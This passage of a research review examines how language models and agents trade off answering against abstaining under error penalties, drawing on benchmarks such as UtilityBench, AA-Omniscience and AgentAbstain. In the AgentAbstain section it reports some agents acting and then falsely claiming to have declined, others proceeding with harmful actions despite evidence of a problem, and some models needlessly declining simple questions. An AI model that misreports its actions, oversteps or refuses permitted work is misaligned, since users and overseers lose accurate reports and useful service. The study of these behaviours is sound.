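| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The external threshold changed the number of answers as intended. It scored clearly higher than the other method at the 50% threshold. At 75% the two scores were too close to separate, and at 90% both were within 0.01 of the score for always abstaining, on a scale from 0 to 1.

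When Moon compared the same number of answers from each method, he found no clear difference in accuracy. The benefit at 50% therefore probably came from answering more questions, not from choosing them better. The models were already fairly good at selecting which questions to answer, and the program adjusted the number of answers to the stated cost, which the models had not done on their own.

This link works only if the estimated chances are accurate. When Moon calibrated the estimates on the trivia questions and used them on PopQA, the program answered 29% of the questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than it would have by always abstaining. Terven and colleagues had the same problem when they moved their estimator from trivia to NQ-Open.

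Kalai and colleagues used a simpler check that didn't rely on a single reply. The model wrote two answers, compared them and abstained if they were inconsistent. When the models were told the scoring rule, this check raised the scores of all four leading models at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, for instance, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

### Training a model to follow the number

Moon also fine-tuned OLMo 3 to follow stated thresholds. He used 2,276 trivia questions and estimated how likely the model was to be right on each. When the prompt stated a threshold of 50% or 90%, he trained the model to give its answer if the estimate was above the threshold and to say "I don't know" otherwise. He then tested the model on thresholds that had not appeared in training.

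He then trained a second version with four thresholds. The table gives the share of questions each version answered, and asterisks mark the thresholds used in that version's training. The last column shows the result an external threshold would have produced.

| Stated threshold | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds | External threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 64%* | 68% |
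| 50% | 31%* | 27%* | 36% |
| 60% | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 75% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 0%* | 0%* | 1% |

The version trained on two thresholds answered fewer questions at 30% than at 50%, whereas a model that weighs costs should answer at least as many at the lower threshold. The version trained on four thresholds didn't have this problem, and it made inconsistent decisions on only 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% for the first version. But it also had 50% more training examples, and Moon trained it only once, so the improvement may not come from the variety of thresholds alone. It also failed a test he had set in advance, mainly because its decisions at a new threshold matched the training rule for that threshold no better than the rule for a neighbouring one.

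Both versions were still sensitive to wording. When Moon asked for a reply of a few words, each answered about 93% of the questions at the 75% threshold, up from 5% or fewer. When the prompt expressed the threshold as a point penalty, the version trained on two thresholds answered 32 to 42% of the questions, and that share did not fall as the penalty rose, so it had learned to respond to one wording rather than to weigh costs.

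Other models may learn more from the same training. In a single run, training on two thresholds raised Qwen2.5 7B's score at the unseen 75% threshold from −0.05 to 0.09 points per question. Reinforcement learning has also produced weak responses to stated penalties, as with the single model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with varying penalties.

### Why the results differ

Larger models followed the threshold better in Moon's test with supplied probabilities. The score rose from 0.01 for the 7B version of OLMo 2 to 0.25 for the 32B version, and from 0.15 for the 8B version of Qwen3 to 0.46 for the 14B version. On questions like those Kalai and colleagues used, the leading models generally abstained detectably more at a threshold of 90% than at 75%, but none of Moon's four released models did.

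But size can't explain why leading models barely responded to higher error penalties in Mohamadi and colleagues' tests or in RiskEval. A model can also score well without following the threshold. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 at the 75% threshold, well above the score for always abstaining, but it abstained at nearly the same rate at every threshold.

Kalai and colleagues told their models the confidence below which to abstain, whereas RiskEval stated a penalty that the model had to convert into a threshold. This difference in wording could explain why only Kalai and colleagues saw a clear response, although they got similar performance in a small comparison where they stated penalties instead. To settle the question, someone would have to give the same leading models both kinds of prompt on the same questions, at penalties as high as 100.

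**Answer format.** Moon's added line had a very large effect on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, but he didn't test it on larger ones. The models Wu and colleagues tested could choose a letter to abstain, yet they chose it too rarely when they could gain nothing by answering, so naming the option isn't always enough to make models abstain when they should.

Prompt chaining and external thresholds, which split the decision into separate steps, worked better than prompts that kept it in one reply. Wu and colleagues' stepwise prompt and RiskEval's instruction to use confidence were both single-reply prompts, and both had little effect. Moon's test with supplied probabilities seems to contradict this pattern, since it also isolated the final decision and the models still did badly. But Moon read the choice from the first token of the reply, while Wu and colleagues let their models reason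 first. None of these experiments directly compared answering immediately with reasoning first. Moon did test a reasoning-trained version of OLMo 3, which abstained 35% of the time at the 75% threshold and 38% at 90%, but 100 questions were too few to show whether that small rise was real.

### Fixed weights or habits of wording

The flat abstention rates may mean that training gives a model a fixed cost weight that instructions barely change. The large penalty sweeps fit this reading, and so does the small effect of the threshold's value within each of Moon's formats.

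A fixed weight doesn't fit the effects of wording, because it would have to produce 20% abstention with one prompt and 91% with another that states the same threshold. Wording could lower the model's confidence instead of changing the weight, but then a line about the form of the reply would have to lower its confidence in most of the answers it would otherwise give. Leading models can also change their behaviour drastically when told to. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions when the prompt gave no rule, and on 1.5% when told never to abstain. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so the model had been right to abstain on most of these questions.

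The other reading is that a model has habits tied to particular wordings, and no single weight describes them all. For the smaller open models, this reading is much better supported. Without the added line, their decisions often didn't fit any stable level of confidence, and the habits OLMo 3 learned in training disappeared when Moon asked for shorter replies.

A cost weight can still describe a model's behaviour under one wording of the prompt. With the added line, Moon's models made consistent decisions and mostly answered questions they could get right, so an observer could estimate an implicit threshold for that prompt. But the estimate would not predict what the same models did without the line.

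The evidence is less clear for the leading models. Those that Kalai and colleagues tested responded to the size of the penalty, but not enough, which suggests that instructions can partly adjust the weight these models give to errors. RiskEval and Mohamadi and colleagues' tests, which found little or no response to the penalty, used a narrower range of wordings than Moon did. A model that is unaffected by a penalty of 100 in one prompt may therefore still abstain on most questions when another prompt gives it a set phrase for abstaining.

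## Comparing deployed models by their errors and abstentions

Developers and testing companies often publish the share of questions a model answered correctly, answered wrongly or didn't answer, but seldom how confident the model was on each question. A buyer can use these rates to see which of two models does better at a given error penalty, but not to work out what penalty would explain either model's choices.

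OpenAI's post on hallucinations includes an example that uses SimpleQA results from the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's published report on the model's testing.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini but makes nearly three times as many errors. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L per 100 questions and o4-mini scores 24 − 75L. GPT-5-thinking-mini therefore scores higher when L is above 2/49, or about 0.04. OpenAI rounds the rates to whole percentages, so the exact threshold could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.06.

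If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, GPT-5-thinking-mini is the better choice for anyone who would deduct at least 0.1 points for a wrong answer. But if the deduction is above about 0.85, a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would outscore both models.

The 0.04 is a break-even point for someone choosing between the two models, not the implicit cost weight of either. Suppose GPT-5-thinking-mini has a 46% chance of being right on 48 questions out of 100 and almost no chance on the other 52, and it answers only the 48. If its confidence is accurate, its threshold could be anywhere up to 46%, and its cost weight anywhere up to 0.85. If it is overconfident and puts its chances at 95% on the 48 and 85% on the 52, its threshold is between 85% and 95% as measured by its own confidence, and its cost weight is between about 6 and 19. The published rates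 would be the same in both cases.

The rates for o4-mini show even less, since the model may be sure of nearly everything. OpenAI presents the comparison as an illustration of strategic guessing, but a model is guessing only if it is unsure, and these rates don't measure how sure the model is.

Differences in knowledge can also look like differences in caution. Suppose two models have accurate confidence and answer only when it is above 50%. Out of 100 questions, the first is 90% confident on 80 and the second on only 30, and both are 20% confident on the rest. The first abstains on 20 questions and makes about 8 errors, while the second abstains on 70 and makes about 3. The second looks more cautious, although both use the same rule.

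### What a hallucination rate counts

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models, runs a benchmark of hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The benchmark's paper, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), suggests that tests based on accuracy alone have helped make models unreliable on facts. In the current version, models answer each of the 3,000 questions once, without tools, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

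Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the version launched in October 2026, gives three main measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The net score rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores abstentions, and a score of 0 means that a model gave as many right answers as wrong ones. This corresponds to an error penalty of 1. The third measure is

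**hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + withheld)**

This formula covers only the questions a model failed to get right, and gives the share that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining or giving part of the answer. On SimpleQA, the rate would be 33% (26/78) for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 99% (75/76) for o4-mini. By comparison, 54% of the answers GPT-5-thinking-mini gave were wrong, as were 76% of o4-mini's.

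A model with a higher hallucination rate can make fewer errors, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model didn't get right. Suppose one model gets 20 questions right and 16 wrong and abstains on 64, while another gets 80 right and 8 wrong and abstains on 12. The first has a hallucination rate of 20% (16 of 80) and the second a rate of 40% (8 of 20), although the second makes half as many errors.

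A model can also get a low rate by declining nearly everything. An earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions, listed the very small model MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, 1%.

A different model leads on each measure in the October version. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

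If the net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, these figures allow a rough estimate of the errors. Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Carbon is then the better choice when the error penalty is above about 0.5, and Fable 5.1 is better below that. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it can't have got more than about 48% right and must have withheld at least part of the answer on roughly half the questions or more.

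Artificial Analysis also uses the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. With these weights, a model can gain practically nothing by replacing an abstention with a right answer. Suppose Fable 5.1 answered one more question in every 100 correctly instead of abstaining. Its accuracy would rise by 1 point, which would add 0.10 points to the index. But its hallucination rate would rise from about 22/32 to 22/31, or by 2.2 points, which would subtract 0.11.

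### When errors have different costs

The measures so far weight all wrong answers equally. Lei and colleagues instead gave each of the 15,000 questions in UtilityBench its own error penalty. Half the questions are answerable, and the other half, taken from AbstentionBench, are ones a model should decline.

| Question | Answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 if right, −L if wrong | −2 |
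| Unanswerable | −L | 1 |

To set the penalties, language models compared the questions four at a time and picked the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it. A statistical model turned these choices into penalties with a median of 2 and a range from 0.07 to 105. For example, the penalty is 0.91 for a question about the body symmetry of an obscure organism and 14.56 for a question about which drug to give a woman with trembling hands.

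The 2 points deducted for needless abstention represent the burden of getting the answer elsewhere, such as from customer support. With V = 1 and C = 2, the threshold for an answerable question is (L − 2)/(1 + L). The threshold is 0 at the median penalty, so a model should always answer such a question. It rises to 81% at a penalty of 14.56.

A model also has to judge whether a question is answerable. If a question is equally likely to be answerable or unanswerable, abstaining scores −0.5 on average. With a penalty of 2, answering also averages −0.5, even if the model gets every answerable question right. The total score therefore depends heavily on recognizing unanswerable questions.

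Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with extended reasoning turned off or at its minimum. Their summary measure, UtilityAUC, ranges from 0 for the worst possible results to 1 for the best. It is a model's average score as the evaluator keeps a growing share of its responses, starting with its answers, and replaces the rest with abstentions. Scores ranged from 0.64 for GPT-5.4 Mini to 0.82 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Accuracy did not predict these scores well. Qwen3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 each got between 60% and 61% of the answerable questions right but scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.75.

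GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on answerable questions but scored lower overall than the older GPT-5. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with Gemini 3.6 Flash. The wrong and withheld shares follow from the published accuracy and answer rates.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| UtilityAUC | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Answerable questions: right | 75.0% | 61.7% |
| Answerable questions: wrong | 22.3% | 15.6% |
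| Answerable questions: withheld | 2.7% | 22.7% |
| Unanswerable questions: answered anyway | 37.6% | 8.1% |

Gemini's advantage depends heavily on the unanswerable questions, as a simpler calculation with the same penalty for every error shows. On the answerable questions alone, Sol does better unless the penalty is above about 8. With the unanswerable half of the benchmark included, Gemini does better at any penalty above about 0.7. If only 5% of the questions were unanswerable, the penalty would have to be above about 6 for Gemini to do better. Unanswerable questions probably make up much less than half of what most users ask.

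Lei and colleagues also compared the two models by subject. Sol did better in subjects where errors had low penalties, and Gemini's relative performance improved as the penalties rose. But neither model seemed to become more cautious where penalties were higher. Gemini declined to define hearsay, a standard legal term. It also declined to say what kind of drink a Stinger and a Lynchburg Lemonade are, although the prompt described both as cocktails.

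The ranking also depends on the cost assigned to a needless abstention. When Lei and colleagues recalculated the scores with costs from 0 to 64, the order of the models changed little between 0.5 and 4. Larger changes began at 8, and high costs favoured models like Sol that attempt more of the answerable questions.

The error penalties are uncertain because they are based on language models' judgements. Six of the seven judges were also among the 20 models that Lei and colleagues tested, though they judged the questions, not each other's answers. As a check, 25 postgraduate students compared 1,500 of the questions, and the rank correlation between their judgements and the models' was 0.71. This supports the order of the penalties, but not their size. Lei and colleagues set the median penalty at 2, partly because studies of financial decisions have found that people weigh losses about twice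 as heavily as gains. A median of 10 would keep the questions in the same order, but a model would need to be much more confident before answering most of them.

### Extended reasoning and a hint to abstain

Lei and colleagues then turned on extended reasoning for four of the models. GPT-5.6 Luna offers several levels, and the table shows the highest.

| Model | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined | All questions answered | UtilityAUC |
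|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61% → 77% | 79% → 63% | 55% → 67% | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58% → 76% | 86% → 68% | 49% → 64% | 0.73 → 0.73 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 68% → 75% | 85% → 76% | 54% → 58% | 0.77 → 0.77 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60% → 74% | 82% → 58% | 50% → 69% | 0.75 → 0.69 |

With reasoning, all four models became more accurate and answered more questions. A model that can solve more problems should answer more of them, so the higher answer rate doesn't show that reasoning made the models give errors less weight. On the answerable questions, Luna's wrong answers fell from about 27% to 19%. The losses came from the unanswerable questions. Reasoning may have made the models more confident in baseless answers to those questions, or more likely to answer at any given level of confidence.

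Every prompt in the comparison of 20 models included the same hint, which told the model to answer only if it had enough information and was confident, and otherwise to reply with the set phrase "I cannot answer". Moon's experiments suggest that naming such a phrase can change abstention far more than stating a threshold does. Lei and colleagues tested four models without the hint, and again with a different instruction to weigh the consequences of a wrong answer before deciding. The table gives their UtilityAUC scores.

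| Model | No added prompt | Hint to abstain | Weigh the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Without an added prompt, all four models answered more than 70% of the questions, although they should have declined half. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked last in this condition but first with the instruction about consequences. Companies that build a chatbot on one of these models usually add their own system prompt, so leaderboard rankings may not hold for the finished products.

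Lei and colleagues also ordered the responses to 3,000 of the questions by the models' stated confidence, instead of only by whether the models had answered. This raised UtilityAUC for all five models tested, by 0.056 to 0.065 without the hint and by 0.029 to 0.043 with it. The models' confidence therefore helped to separate good responses from bad ones in ways that their choices did not, and an answer rate leaves this information out.

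### Agents that should hold back

An AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks, so its mistakes can include actions, such as cancelling the wrong flight. *AgentAbstain* tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. Each pair consists of a task the agent should carry out and a version with a single change that makes acting wrong. In one example, a user asks for a briefing on a policy document and says the approved version is from 2024, but the official register lists one from 2025.

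An agent passes a pair only if it carries out the first task and explicitly declines the second or asks for clarification. An agent that always acts or always declines scores 0%. The table shows three of the 17 models and the average for all 17.

| Model | Acted when it should | Declined when it should | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
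| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are practically tied, but they would suit different users. If half of all tasks should be declined, Opus would be the better choice if failing to decline were at least slightly worse than failing to act. If only 1 task in 20 should be declined, failing to decline would have to be at least about 20 times as bad as failing to act for Opus to be the better choice.

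This calculation treats all failures to decline as equally bad, which they aren't. Across all the models, the runs on tasks to decline ended in four ways:

- In 59.9%, the agent explicitly declined or asked for clarification.
- In 17.8%, it took no harmful action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong.
- In 19.7%, it went ahead without objecting.
- In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have declined.

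*AgentAbstain* counts silent inaction as a failure because the user learns nothing from it. Giving it partial credit leaves the ranking essentially unchanged. The scores are more sensitive, since full credit would raise the average success rate on these tasks from about 60% to 78%. The effect would be especially large for Kimi K2.5, which halted silently in 37.6% of its runs. Someone estimating how heavily an agent weighs harmful actions should count these runs as holding back, but someone deciding whether to rely on the agent might not.

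The agents weren't more cautious on tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Their final replies amounted to refusals in 63.0% of runs on these tasks and 62.0% of runs on tasks that only required a report. If they had given more weight to mistakes with lasting effects, the gap should have been larger, provided the problems were equally easy to notice in both kinds of task.

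Some of the problems became apparent only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already retrieved evidence of the problem but continued anyway. It may not have recognized what the evidence meant, or it may have recognized the problem and given it too little weight.

### Differences outside the model

A deployed product includes more than a language model, and the other parts can change its errors and abstentions.

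Web search can change which of two models hallucinates less. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test of 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-ups. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 53.8%. With it, the rates were about 30% and 38.2%. Search gives a model more information, so it should answer more questions correctly even if its cost weight stays the same.

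Many products have a safety filter that can block a request before the model replies. An evaluator who records this as a refusal attributes the filter's decision to the model. Artificial Analysis notes that questions blocked by every available interface may lower a model's score, though it considers the effect immaterial. It also labels one leaderboard entry for Claude Fable 5 "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which suggests that an older model answers some of the questions. If so, that entry's published rates combine results from two models.

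A new version of a model can change how readily it abstains. In *AgentAbstain*, newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by declining more of the tasks they should decline, while later models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting but worse at declining. Changes to a benchmark can also affect scores. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell even though the models were the same.

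**Hedged answers.** Evaluators draw the line between answering and abstaining in different places. Lei and colleagues count asking for clarification or correcting a false premise as an abstention. Artificial Analysis has a category for partial answers, which lower a model's hallucination rate just as abstentions do. Suppose a model answers 30 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, abstains on 30, and hedges on another 20, with 5 right guesses and 15 wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is 54% (35 errors) if the grader counts the hedges as answers, and 29% (20 errors) if the grader counts them as abstentions.
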